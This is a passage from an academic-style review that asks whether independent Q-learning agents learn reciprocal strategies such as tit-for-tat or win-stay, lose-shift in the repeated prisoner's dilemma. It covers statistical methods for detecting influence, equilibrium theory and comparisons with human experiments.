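the log of the probability of all players' records together.

Suppose that in ten rounds a player's moves match tit-for-tat nine times and grim trigger seven times, and that σ, the probability that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes, is 0.9. Tit-for-tat would produce this record with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, and grim trigger with probability 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.0005. The record is 81 times as likely under tit-for-tat, so this player counts almost entirely toward tit-for-tat's share. A player whose moves matched both strategies equally often would not help distinguish them.

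Researchers can use the method to compare populations. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI opponent. When players could communicate repeatedly rather than only before play, the estimated share of grim trigger fell by 43 percentage points and that of always-cooperate rose to 40%.

Kasberger and colleagues applied this method to Q-learners. Human players' mistakes show how their partners respond to them, but a Q-learner that has stopped exploring makes no mistakes. The researchers therefore had each trained pair play 50 more rounds and forced one agent to depart from its strategy in three randomly chosen rounds. They then fitted the shares to the other agent's moves, using 1,000 pairs for each setting and 25 candidate strategies.

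When agents had one round of memory, Kasberger and colleagues could check their estimates against labels read directly from the Q-tables. At γ = 0.9 and R = 48, the two methods agreed to within about two percentage points on every named strategy. Kasberger and colleagues describe the differences across all settings as few and minor, which seems fair for most strategies but less so for tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.95 and R = 40, 18.5% of agents played tit-for-tat according to the Q-tables, including the suspicious version that opens with defection. The estimates were 13.8% for ordinary tit-for-tat and 12.2% for the suspicious version, or 26% together, which is a noticeably different answer to how many agents reciprocate. The likely reason is that many agents followed rules that were not on the list, and three forced moves were too few to separate these rules from the nearest candidate.

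The list of strategies matters even more. Kasberger and colleagues refitted the Q-learners using only the strategies that had a share of at least 5% among human players in the same game. At R = 48, σ fell from 0.99 to 0.69 when γ was 0.9, and from 0.99 to 0.65 when γ was 0.95. Both are poor fits, since coin tosses would match any strategy half the time. The human list lacked strategies that the Q-learners often used. But the estimated shares add up to 100% whatever is on the list, so a reader could not tell from the shares alone that anything was missing.

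σ also means something different for Q-learners that no longer explore than it does for people. These agents carry out their strategies perfectly, so a σ below 1 means that the strategies on the list don't fully match their behaviour. With the full list, σ was at least 0.98 for agents that remembered one round. For agents that remembered two or three, it was between 0.83 and 0.92 in the settings that most favoured cooperation. The estimated shares for those agents are less reliable, and there are no hand-read labels to check them against.

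Simulations give a more favourable picture, but under easier conditions. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) generated data from 32 artificial players of four known types who followed their type 90% of the time. In one version of the game, the average estimates came within 0.3 percentage points of the true shares. In another, the estimate for one type, whose true share was 18.8%, had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across simulations. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) ran a similar check with 100 simulated data sets and also recovered the types. Both checks show that the method can find the right shares when its list of candidate strategies includes the ones the players use, but they don't test what happens when strategies are missing from the list, which is the bigger danger with learning programs.

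The method also assumes that each player keeps one strategy throughout its record, but a learner's strategy changes during training. Kasberger and colleagues studied only agents that had finished learning. To follow the shares over training, a researcher could save copies of the agents at intervals, stop each copy from learning, and record new games between them.

### Predicting one agent from another's past

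A more general approach needs no list of strategies. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed that one series of events causes another, in a limited statistical sense, if its past improves predictions of the other that already use the other's own past. Transfer entropy expresses this improvement in bits. With one round of history, the transfer from agent Y to agent X is

$$T_{Y \to X} = I(X_{t+1};\, Y_t \mid X_t),$$

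the information that Y's current move gives about X's next move when X's current move is already known.

In the earlier example, an agent repeats its own last move with probability 0.9 and its partner plays tit-for-tat. The transfer entropy from the partner to the agent is 0 bits, because the partner's move adds no information about the agent's next move once the agent's own last move is known. The transfer entropy from the agent to the partner is 0.47 bits, because the agent's current move determines the partner's next one. Transfer entropy therefore identifies the partner as the one responding. Ordinary mutual information, the information that two series share, cannot do this because it is the same in both directions. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) gives this difference as its reason for using transfer entropy.

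Transfer entropy ignores whether a response is kind or unkind, so tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat have the same transfer entropy against a given partner. It also does not solve the missing-data problem. If either agent never changes its move, the measure is 0, so two tit-for-tat players in unbroken cooperation appear to have no influence on each other.

Drift is as much of a problem for transfer entropy as it was for simple counts. The standard test shuffles one agent's moves in time, recomputes the transfer entropy, repeats this 200 times, and reports influence if the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this test goes wrong. They trained Q-learners for 12,000 rounds in a public goods game, with exploration fading over roughly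 the first 8,000, and then paired learners from separate runs. These learners had never met, so any influence the test reported was an error. It should have reported influence in about 5% of the 2,000 pairs, but it did so in all of them.

Shuffling removes one agent's trend, while the real series keeps both, so the real series always looks more connected than the shuffled ones. Conditioning on an agent's own last move does not prevent this, and mutual information failed just as completely. Letting each learner's exploration fade at its own rate made no difference either, which fits the covariance formula above, since any two trends will usually covary. Keeping exploration constant lowered the error rate to 23.5%, and errors remained because learning itself changes how the agents behave. With neural-network Q-learners, the error rate was 44%.

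A threshold high enough to remove every false link would also have removed more than a fifth of the true ones. The false links had a median transfer of 0.012 bits and reached 0.018, while some true links, in games where learners did affect one another, were below 0.0075 bits.

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies, which gave these error rates for pairs that had never met.

| Remedy | Public goods, one learner per run | Public goods, four learners per run | Coordination game, four learners per run |
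|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the last 4,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle moves only within 32 blocks of training time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Also condition on the block of training time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling moves only within blocks. This applies the idea of windows to the shuffled series that the test uses for comparison, so each one keeps the trend from block to block and loses only the order of moves inside each block. The method worked in two of the three settings, and in the one setting where they varied the number of blocks, any number from 16 to 256 gave similar results. But no remedy brought the error rate down to 5% when four learners trained together in the social dilemma, which is closer to Cleanup or Harvest than a single learner facing a fixed opponent is. For such games, running the same kind of control,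 with agents paired from separate runs, is safer than assuming that the nominal 5% holds.

Block shuffling can also hide real influence that builds up slowly. In one experiment, some agents gradually changed how much they cooperated during training and affected the learners that shared a game with them. The test detected this influence in 43% of pairs with block shuffling and in 58% when it used only the last 4,000 rounds. For the same reason, the test might miss an agent that becomes more cooperative over thousands of rounds because its partner is doing so. That omission is tolerable here because the agent would be learning from its partner's behaviour over training, not reciprocating within an episode.

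More elaborate methods rely on similar assumptions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) uses the PCMCI+ algorithm to search recorded play for links between agents, conditioning on several steps of past states, actions and rewards. It must assume that the agents' hidden intentions directly affect only their actions at the same moment. A policy that changes over training is a hidden influence that lasts for thousands of steps, so logs of a whole training run are likely to violate this assumption.

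### Influence in a graph network

Eccles and colleagues used a neural network to look for influence in Cleanup, where one selfish innovator trained with four imitators. No single move counted as cooperation, so they trained the network to predict each agent's next action from recorded play. Its input was a graph with a node for every agent, apple and piece of waste, and an edge in each direction between every two nodes. The agents' nodes held their position, orientation, last action, last reward and type. As the network processed an episode, it kept a vector of 32 numbers for each edge. The researchers took the norm of this vector as the influence of one node on the other, in Granger's sense.

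One study compared a group of purely selfish agents with two kinds of imitator, one that used a hand-coded score for niceness and one that learned the score.

| Agents trained together | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish agent to selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators with hand-coded niceness | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Imitators with learned niceness | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
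| Selfish agents only | – | – | – | 0.27 |

With hand-coded niceness, the innovator's influence on the imitators is more than three times either of the other figures in the same row, which would be hard to attribute to chance. With learned niceness, that influence is 0.35, only 0.08 above the figure for selfish agents. Eccles and colleagues report one average for each kind of pair but not how much it varies between training runs, so it is unclear whether the 0.08 gap reflects a real difference.

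Any comparison between rows is also problematic, because each row comes from a separately trained network and an edge norm has no fixed unit. Two networks can make equally good predictions with different norms if one stores the same information in larger numbers and its later layers give those numbers less weight. Comparisons within a row are safer, because the same network produced all the figures. In the row for learned niceness, the innovator's influence on the imitators is about 1.7 times their influence on it, which is better evidence of one-way influence than the comparison with 0.27.

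A measure based on Granger's definition would be easier to compare across groups. A researcher could train one network that sees the innovator's behaviour and another that does not, and report how much worse the second predicts the imitators' actions. This loss of accuracy would have the same unit for every group.

Even a reliable measure of influence would not establish reciprocity. *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2018) introduced edge norms and found that a larger norm helps to predict which object or animal an agent will move towards or away from. In its experiments, agents influenced one another more when apples were scarce, because they were competing for them. In Cleanup, a free-rider that heads for the apples whenever someone else starts cleaning is strongly influenced by the cleaner, but it does the opposite of reciprocating. Eccles and colleagues describe a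 typical episode in which the innovator goes to clean and several imitators join it. This supports reciprocity more directly than the norms do, because it shows the direction of the response.

With access to the simulator, a researcher can change an action and see what follows. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training cooperative teams, does something similar with a learned model of the game. It predicts two futures that differ only in one agent's action and measures how far the teammates' futures diverge. This removes the effect of shared trends, provided the model is accurate. But the teammates' futures could also diverge because the action changed their surroundings, such as by removing an apple they would have eaten. To study reciprocity, a researcher would compare a helpful action with a harmful one and measure how much the recipient then helps or harms the agent that acted.

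## Which reciprocal strategies can two independent learners settle on?

Tests and training logs can show whether two agents reciprocate, but not why they learned one strategy rather than another. Theory partly explains this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Learning can settle only where neither player would gain by changing its strategy. Few strategies meet this condition, and tit-for-tat does not.

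### Strategies that are best replies to themselves

Usui and Ueda analyse two players who take turns learning. Each player learns the best reply to the other's current strategy while the other keeps that strategy fixed. Learning has settled when neither player changes its strategy on its turn. If both players then use the same strategy, it must be a best reply to itself.

At a resting point, each player's strategy must be the best reply to the other's in all four states, including those the players would reach only by mistake. This is because a Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually visit every state and correct the values it has stored there. The requirement is stricter than Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy given how play actually goes. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate are in Nash equilibrium if γ is high enough, because neither gains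 by defecting first. To be a resting point, tit-for-tat would also have to prescribe the best move after someone has defected.

Usui and Ueda solved the equations for all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies and found three resting points:

- Always-defect is a resting point at any γ.
- Grim trigger is one if γ > (T − R)/(T − P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift is one if γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The earlier analysis covered only pairs of identical strategies. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, cite later work that found no additional resting points among pairs of different strategies. This result doesn't cover strategies that cooperate with probabilities between 0 and 1, which a policy-gradient learner can represent but a Q-learner that takes the higher-valued action cannot.

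### Why tit-for-tat fails

Suppose the co-player plays tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12) and γ = 0.9. In the last round the learner cooperated and the co-player defected, so the state is CD. The co-player will now cooperate, copying the learner's last move. If the learner also follows tit-for-tat, it defects and earns 50. In the next round it cooperates while the co-player defects, and it earns 12. The two go on alternating, which is worth

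$$\frac{T+\gamma S}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{50+10.8}{0.19} = 320.$$

If the learner instead keeps cooperating after the defection, both cooperate from then on, which is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400. The table gives the same comparison for every state.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat's next move | Value of following tit-for-tat | Value of always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | 400 | 400 |
| CD | D | 320 | 400 |
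| DC | C | 300 | 372 |
| DD | D | 250 | 372 |

The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore always-cooperate. The co-player learns next, and its best reply to always-cooperate is always-defect. The first player then learns always-defect too, so a pair that began with one tit-for-tat player reaches permanent mutual defection after three turns of learning.

Changing the payoffs would not make tit-for-tat the best reply to itself. A tit-for-tat player copies the learner's last move, so its next move is the same after CC as after CD. The learner therefore faces the same choice in both states, and the same move is best in both, but tit-for-tat would have it cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Usui and Ueda found one exception, when T + S = R + P and γ has the one exact value that makes the two moves equally good. Otherwise the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, always defect,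 repeat one's own last move or reverse it, depending on the payoffs and γ. None of these depends on what the co-player did, so a learner facing tit-for-tat may learn to cooperate but has no reason to reciprocate.

A similar argument rules out every strategy that responds differently to CD and DC. When one player is in state CD, the other is in DC, so two copies of such a strategy make opposite moves in the next round. Each player's future depends only on the moves the two players make in that round. Both moves can therefore be best replies only if it is best to defect when the co-player is about to cooperate, and to cooperate when the co-player is about to defect. But after CC the two copies are in the same state and make the same move, which would then not be a best reply.

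This leaves eight strategies. In five of them, a player who defects on a cooperator does at least as well afterwards as if it had cooperated, so it keeps the extra T − R and the strategy fails. The other three are the ones Usui and Ueda found by working through all sixteen cases.

This also limits how reciprocal a resting point can be. When a strategy responds to CD and DC in the same way, the reciprocity index introduced earlier reduces to half the difference between $p_{CC}$ and $p_{DD}$. The index can then be at most 0.5, which is the score of grim trigger, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat.

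Learners can settle on tit-for-tat if they have fewer strategies to choose from. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* proves that a population of learners can converge to it when their strategies are restricted to a line running from always-defect to tit-for-tat, a restriction the paper calls an idealization. That line excludes always-cooperate, the best reply in the example above. If the learners start out reciprocal enough, each learning step makes every one of them more reciprocal.

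### When win-stay, lose-shift holds

Suppose the co-player plays win-stay, lose-shift and both players have just cooperated. If the learner defects, one round of mutual defection follows and then both cooperate again, so its payoffs change in only two rounds. As calculated earlier for γ = 0.9, it gains 10 points in the first round and loses 13.5 in the second, so cooperating is better by 3.5 points.

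In general, cooperating is better if R + γR > T + γP, which gives

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

The other states add no further condition. After DD the co-player is about to cooperate, as it is after CC, so the comparison is the same. After CD or DC the co-player is about to defect, so the learner does best to defect too, which earns P rather than S and brings both players back to cooperation one round sooner.

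Since γ is below 1, the condition can hold only if T − R < R − P. One round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by R − P, and this loss has to outweigh the gain from defecting, T − R. Grim trigger works at a lower γ because its punishment never ends.

| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger needs γ above | Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
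| 50, 32, 25, 12 | 0.72 | Impossible |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Impossible |

The last row contains the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. With them, defecting gains 2 points and one round of punishment takes away 2 points before discounting, so win-stay, lose-shift never quite deters defection. If Q-learners with one round of memory never settle on it under these payoffs, that is evidence about the game and only weak evidence about the learners.

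Grim trigger remains a resting point in that game, but it sustains little cooperation when players make mistakes. If each player makes the wrong move in 1% of rounds, two grim-trigger players cooperate until the first mistake, then return to cooperation only when both make a mistake in the same round. In the long run, both cooperate in about 0.5% of rounds, compared with about 96% for two win-stay, lose-shift players.

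The theory also depends on learners visiting every state, as an experiment with grim trigger shows. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger player at γ = 0.2, where the best reply was always-defect. The Q-learner learned grim trigger instead, because its first defection ended mutual cooperation for good and it could update the value of defecting in that state only once. When the grim-trigger player erred in 1% of rounds, the learner returned to mutual cooperation often enough to learn always-defect. For the same reason, a Q-learner that stops exploring early may keep a tit-for-tat policy that further experience would have changed.

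### From always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Listing the strategies that learners can settle on doesn't show which one they will reach. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Q-learner in self-play can move from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Both players choose their moves from the same Q-table. The first version of the theorem assumes that there is no exploration, that both players have just defected, and that the table initially favours defection in every state.

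On the way, the learner passes through a strategy that cooperates only after DD. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift, and Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift. The table below works through an example with the payoffs used earlier, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, showing the stored values of the four actions that matter.

| | Defect after DD | Cooperate after DD | Defect after CC | Cooperate after CC | Strategy |
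|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 280 | 370 | 350 | Always-defect |
| After 51 rounds | 279.9 | 280 | 370 | 350 | Lose-shift |
| After 57 rounds | 279.9 | 303.1 | 348.9 | 350 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Long run | 279.9 | 308.3 | 348.9 | 400 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

At first both players defect in every round. Permanent mutual defection (DD) is worth 250, so the value of defecting after DD falls from 300 towards 250. The value of cooperating after DD stays at 280 because the learner has not yet tried it. After 51 rounds the value of defecting has dropped below 280, and the learner starts cooperating after DD.

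The players now alternate, both cooperating after DD and both defecting after CC. Defecting after CC takes them back to DD, so the value of defecting there falls from 370 towards 321, the value of this alternation. After three alternations it is below 350, the value of cooperating after CC, which has not yet been updated. Each learner therefore switches to cooperating after CC too. Both players then cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating after CC rises to 400.

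The theorem's assumptions about starting values make these switches happen. Bertrand and colleagues call the values optimistic, because untried cooperation must look better than what the learner is currently earning. In this example:

- Cooperating after DD must start above 250. Otherwise defection never falls below it and the learner never tries cooperating.
- Cooperating after CC must start above 321. Otherwise defecting after CC stays ahead and the players alternate for good.
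- Cooperating after CC must also start below 400. Otherwise its value would fall once the players cooperated, and the learner might switch back.

Two further conditions keep the learner from going back to defecting after DD before it has changed its response to CC. The initial value of cooperating after DD must be below 321, and the initial value of defecting after DD must be below that of cooperating after CC.

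A second theorem adds random exploration. If exploration and the learning rate are both small enough, the learner very probably reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift, in a number of rounds proportional to one over the learning rate. The proof shows that exploratory moves are too rare to change the other stored values much. The theorem does not guarantee full cooperation, because two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, cooperation became more likely as exploration and the learning rate fell. It disappeared when each player took its lower-valued action 20% of the time, because win-stay, lose-shift was then no longer a resting point.

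### How far the proof reaches

The shared table explains much of this result. Without exploration, two players who start in the same state and read from the same table always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur and the learner never earns T or S. It in effect chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it never faces the dilemma.

The learner therefore doesn't learn to retaliate. Win-stay, lose-shift defects after CD, but the learner started with an always-defect policy that already did so, and its values for that state haven't changed. With exploration, the proof again relies on those values barely changing. The theorems therefore show how cooperation can emerge among players that already punish defection, but not how punishment emerges, which matters more for reciprocity. Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis.

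The assumptions about starting values also limit where the theorems apply. A table that starts at zero, as Usui and Ueda's does, fails the first condition whenever P is positive. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner against random play. That gives every state the same values, so it cannot exactly meet their assumptions, which require a higher value for cooperating after CC than after DD. The assumptions are stricter than necessary, though. In the example above, starting from the values that random play produces (375 for defecting and 363.5 for cooperating) still leads through lose-shift to win-stay, lose-shift. The theorems also cover only learners that remember one round.

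### Two separate learners

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each player its own table of action values. The players learned with Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the learner's average behaviour there, including exploration, rather than by its best action alone.

They first worked out that win-stay, lose-shift needs a higher γ to be a resting point when players explore, because random moves make a co-player that is punishing behave more like one that is not. With T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, their formula gives a threshold of 0.67 without exploration and 0.84 when each player picks its move at random in 10% of rounds, while at 20% no γ is high enough.

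They then measured how often agents reach win-stay, lose-shift from random starting points in games with less temptation to defect, such as one with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. The results depended heavily on how the agents learned.

| How the players learn | Share reaching win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Both jump straight to the best reply | At most 4 of 256 strategy pairs |
| Both move gradually, with exact average payoffs | At most 40–50% |
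| Both learn from samples of actual play | 80% or more in favourable settings |

Giving the learners exact information made them cooperate less. When they learn from samples, chance runs of good or bad outcomes sometimes reverse the order of two stored values and knock a pair out of its current strategies. In the simulations, the share of pairs playing always-defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that pairs were harder to knock out of win-stay, lose-shift. The agents needed around a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation when they updated after every round, and around 100,000 when they collected several thousand rounds before each update.

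This is better evidence of emergent reciprocity than the self-play theorems. Separate learners often make different moves, so they experience being exploited, and their random starting values did not generally lead them to punish defection. However, the evidence comes from simulations of games in which cooperation was relatively easy to sustain.

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) examines how stable pairs of strategies are when Q-learners never stop exploring. Such learners never settle permanently, so the useful measure is how much time they spend in each pair. A pair should last longer when the better action in each state has a much higher value than the other, because it then takes more bad luck to reverse their order. Meylahn and Schäfer compared these differences in value for win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect to predict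 which would dominate. Their predictions matched the simulations well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of classification accuracy.

A rough version of this comparison, ignoring exploration, shows how much the payoffs matter. In the game from Barfuss and Meylahn, with γ = 0.99, the smallest margin is 0.49 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.2 for always-defect. With T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12 and γ = 0.9, it is 3.5 for win-stay, lose-shift, as calculated above, and 13 for always-defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is a resting point in both games, but in the second one, learners that keep exploring would probably defect most of the time. Raising R to 48 in the second game increases the margin for win-stay, lose-shift to 18.7, which reverses the prediction.

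### What longer memory adds

When learners remember two rounds, there are too many strategies to check one at a time. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, derives a condition that any deterministic strategy must meet to form such an equilibrium, and proves that three new strategies do form one. It isn't known how many others there are.

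Two of the three are delayed versions of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, which respond to the round before last and ignore the latest one. Odd and even rounds then form two separate games. Consecutive rounds of each game are two rounds apart, so the discount factor between them is γ², and the thresholds for the undelayed strategies apply to γ² instead of γ. For delayed win-stay, lose-shift with T = 50, R = 40 and P = 25, γ must exceed 0.82, compared with 0.67 without the delay.

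The third strategy, all-or-none, cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds. A single defection from mutual cooperation therefore brings two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. This punishment is twice as long as under win-stay, lose-shift, so it can deter defection where win-stay, lose-shift cannot. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all-or-none is a resting point if γ is above about 0.62. Remembering a second round therefore makes forgiving cooperation possible in this game, where one round of memory allows only grim trigger.

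Ueda also proves that resting points persist when learners have more memory. If the co-player looks only one round back, remembering more gives the learner no advantage, so its best reply stays the same. Always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift therefore remain resting points for learners with any longer finite memory. Extra memory doesn't make tit-for-tat a resting point in the example above, because always-cooperate is still a better reply to it.

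### Is win-stay, lose-shift a form of reciprocity?

Much of the case for emergent reciprocity in Q-learners depends on whether win-stay, lose-shift counts as reciprocity. Bertrand and colleagues treat it as retaliation in the full game-theoretic sense, because each player's response makes defection unprofitable for the other. Meylahn and Schäfer call it a forgiving reward-punishment strategy.

On the other hand, the strategy returns good for good and harm for harm only if the player itself has just cooperated. After defecting, it does the opposite, so it keeps exploiting a partner that goes on cooperating. A player can also follow it without observing the co-player's move, by repeating a move that earned T or R and changing one that earned P or S. It can therefore be seen as a rule for managing one's own payoffs that sustains cooperation as a side effect when both players use it.

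The objection about exploiting cooperators is weaker when both players use the strategy. After one player defects, the other retaliates in the next round, so the first player's second defection doesn't exploit anyone. It is exploitation only against a partner that doesn't retaliate. A definition of reciprocity that required a player to defect after CD and cooperate after DC would also exclude every deterministic memory-one strategy that two identical learners can settle on, so experiments with such learners couldn't show lasting reciprocity.

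Win-stay, lose-shift seems best described as reciprocity within an established cooperative relationship. If the co-player defects after mutual cooperation, a learner using this strategy defects in response, which protects cooperation from a selfish partner. But the learner has not acquired a general tendency to treat others as they treat it.

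## What do simple Q-learners learn when they play each other?

Researchers have paired Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma since the 1990s. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) chose Q-learning because it needs no model of the environment and can learn during play, which suits a repeated game against an unknown opponent. Kasberger and colleagues point out that this study did not vary the parameters of the game. Later studies did, and what the learners end up doing depends heavily on those parameters.

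*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) varied the agents' learning rate and discount factor in a game with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. The agents never stopped exploring. With a low learning rate and a high discount factor (α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example), both agents learned win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated most of the time. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, both always defected. The paper calls a low learning rate "strong memory" because old estimates last longer, but every agent saw only the last round.

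By the condition in the previous section, win-stay, lose-shift is a resting point in this game if γ is above 0.2. Ding and colleagues found that learners need a higher γ to reach it reliably, and derived the boundary from the choice facing a player whose co-player has just exploited it. If the player retaliates, one round of mutual defection follows and then lasting cooperation, for a total discounted payoff of γ/(1 − γ). If it keeps cooperating while the co-player defects every other round, it alternately earns 1 and −0.2, for a total of (1 − 0.2γ)/(1 − γ²). Retaliation is worth more only if γ is above 0.57.

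They derived a second limit for the learning rate, about 0.51 at γ = 0.9, and both limits matched their simulations well. Near the second limit, some pairs settled into the pattern in which one agent tolerates exploitation. Such a pair cooperates 75% of the time, although the exploited agent never retaliates.

### Q-learners and people in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues ran a larger experiment and compared the results with human play. They kept T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and combined three values of R with four of γ to make twelve games. For each game they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round. Exploration began at 100% and fell below 1% after about 9,000 rounds. Training ended when neither agent's preferred actions had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a total of one billion rounds. The researchers then measured each pair's cooperation rate over 1,000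 more rounds with learning turned off.

The human data for eight of the games came from earlier laboratory studies. The researchers ran the other four, those with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.9, with 240 participants. Each game continued after every round with probability γ, and participants changed partners between games.

| γ | R = 32: Q-learners, people | R = 40: Q-learners, people | R = 48: Q-learners, people |
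|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.90 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games. Kasberger and colleagues write in their main text that the Q-learners' cooperation never exceeds 60%, but their table shows 66% for R = 48 and γ = 0.9, and the gap they report between people and Q-learners in that game matches the table.

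Eight of the twelve differences are statistically significant. The other four don't show that people and Q-learners behaved alike. One of them, at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, is 41 percentage points, the third largest of the twelve. The Q-learner pairs in that game had a standard deviation of 45 points, so many must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever. The test compares ranks rather than averages, and a pair that always cooperates ranks above every human group. With only six human groups, even a large difference in averages can fail to reach significance.

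Grim trigger could sustain cooperation in every game except the one with R = 32 and γ = 0.5, where the Q-learners never cooperated. In four of the other eleven games, they cooperated in less than 3% of rounds, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is a poor predictor of whether learners will reach it.

### Which strategies the pairs settled on

The learners remembered one round, so their strategies could be read from the Q-table. The shares below are for the four games that most favour cooperation.

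| Strategy | R = 40, γ = 0.90 | R = 48, γ = 0.90 | R = 40, γ = 0.95 | R = 48, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 43% | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Always-cooperate | 6% | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 8% | 19% | 6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 7% | 56% | 9% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 18% | 7% | 18% | 10% |

Cooperation and reciprocity peak in different games. Cooperation is highest at R = 48 and γ = 0.9, where tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift together account for 23% of agents. Their combined share peaks at 37% when R = 40 and γ = 0.95, where cooperation is 11 percentage points lower. When R is 48, most agents use win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. If these agents were mostly paired with one another, they accounted for about 28 of the 66 percentage points of cooperation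 at γ = 0.9.

People used quite different strategies. Kasberger and colleagues estimated how common each strategy was, using the strategy frequency method described earlier. In these four games, the tit-for-tat and grim trigger families together accounted for 83% to 95% of strategies, with plain tit-for-tat alone at 24% to 37%. Most grim-trigger players used lenient versions that tolerate one or two defections before retaliating. Neither win-stay, lose-shift nor win-shift, lose-shift had an appreciable share.

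People reciprocated in most cases, and Q-learners in a minority. This compares what each had learned by the time they were measured, and they had learned in very different ways. The participants came to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience dealing with others, and they changed partners after every game. Each Q-learner started with no experience and played with only one co-player.

### Cooperating only after mutual defection

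Kasberger and colleagues explain how a pair of Q-learners can learn win-shift, lose-shift, which leaves them alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. As in the self-play example in the previous section, mutual defection first lowers the stored value of defecting after DD until cooperating looks better. Because the two agents have separate tables, they also have to switch at about the same time. If they do, both earn R, and cooperating after DD looks even better. Both still prefer to defect after CC, so they return to DD in the next round.

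The self-play learner then began to cooperate after CC as well, and because both players used the same table, they switched together. If a learner with its own table makes this change alone, it cooperates while its co-player defects, so it earns 12 instead of 25. This is probably one reason so many pairs stop before this step.

Win-shift, lose-shift is never a best reply to itself. After DD the co-player cooperates, so defecting earns T instead of R. Both players then defect, returning to DD in the same round as they would have without the deviation. The deviation therefore gains T − R without lowering later payoffs. At R = 48 this gain is only 2 points, compared with a total value of 371 for continuing the cycle at γ = 0.9, though Kasberger and colleagues call it considerable.

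A learner can easily miss a 2-point gain from deviating, because the deviation leads to DC, a state that the cycle never visits. The stored value of that state may date from when both agents always defected. If that value is 300, defecting after DD seems to be worth 50 + 0.9 × 300 = 320, which is 51 less than cooperating, although it is really worth 2 more. Each visit to DC moves its value 15% of the way towards the true figure of 359, so defection looks better only after 21 visits. With R = 40 the same calculation gives four visits, because the deviation gains 10 points and the cycle is worth less. This fits the shares in the table, where raising R from 40 to 48 increases win-shift, lose-shift from 7% to 56% at γ = 0.9.

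The strategy is not a form of reciprocity, because it never answers cooperation with cooperation. It even rewards a co-player that has just defected. Against always-defect, it cooperates every other round, earning 12 and 25 in turn while the defector earns 50 and 25. Someone who saw only that two learners using the strategy cooperated 50% of the time, or that their moves always matched, could easily mistake it for partial reciprocity.

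### What changes when the learners explore more

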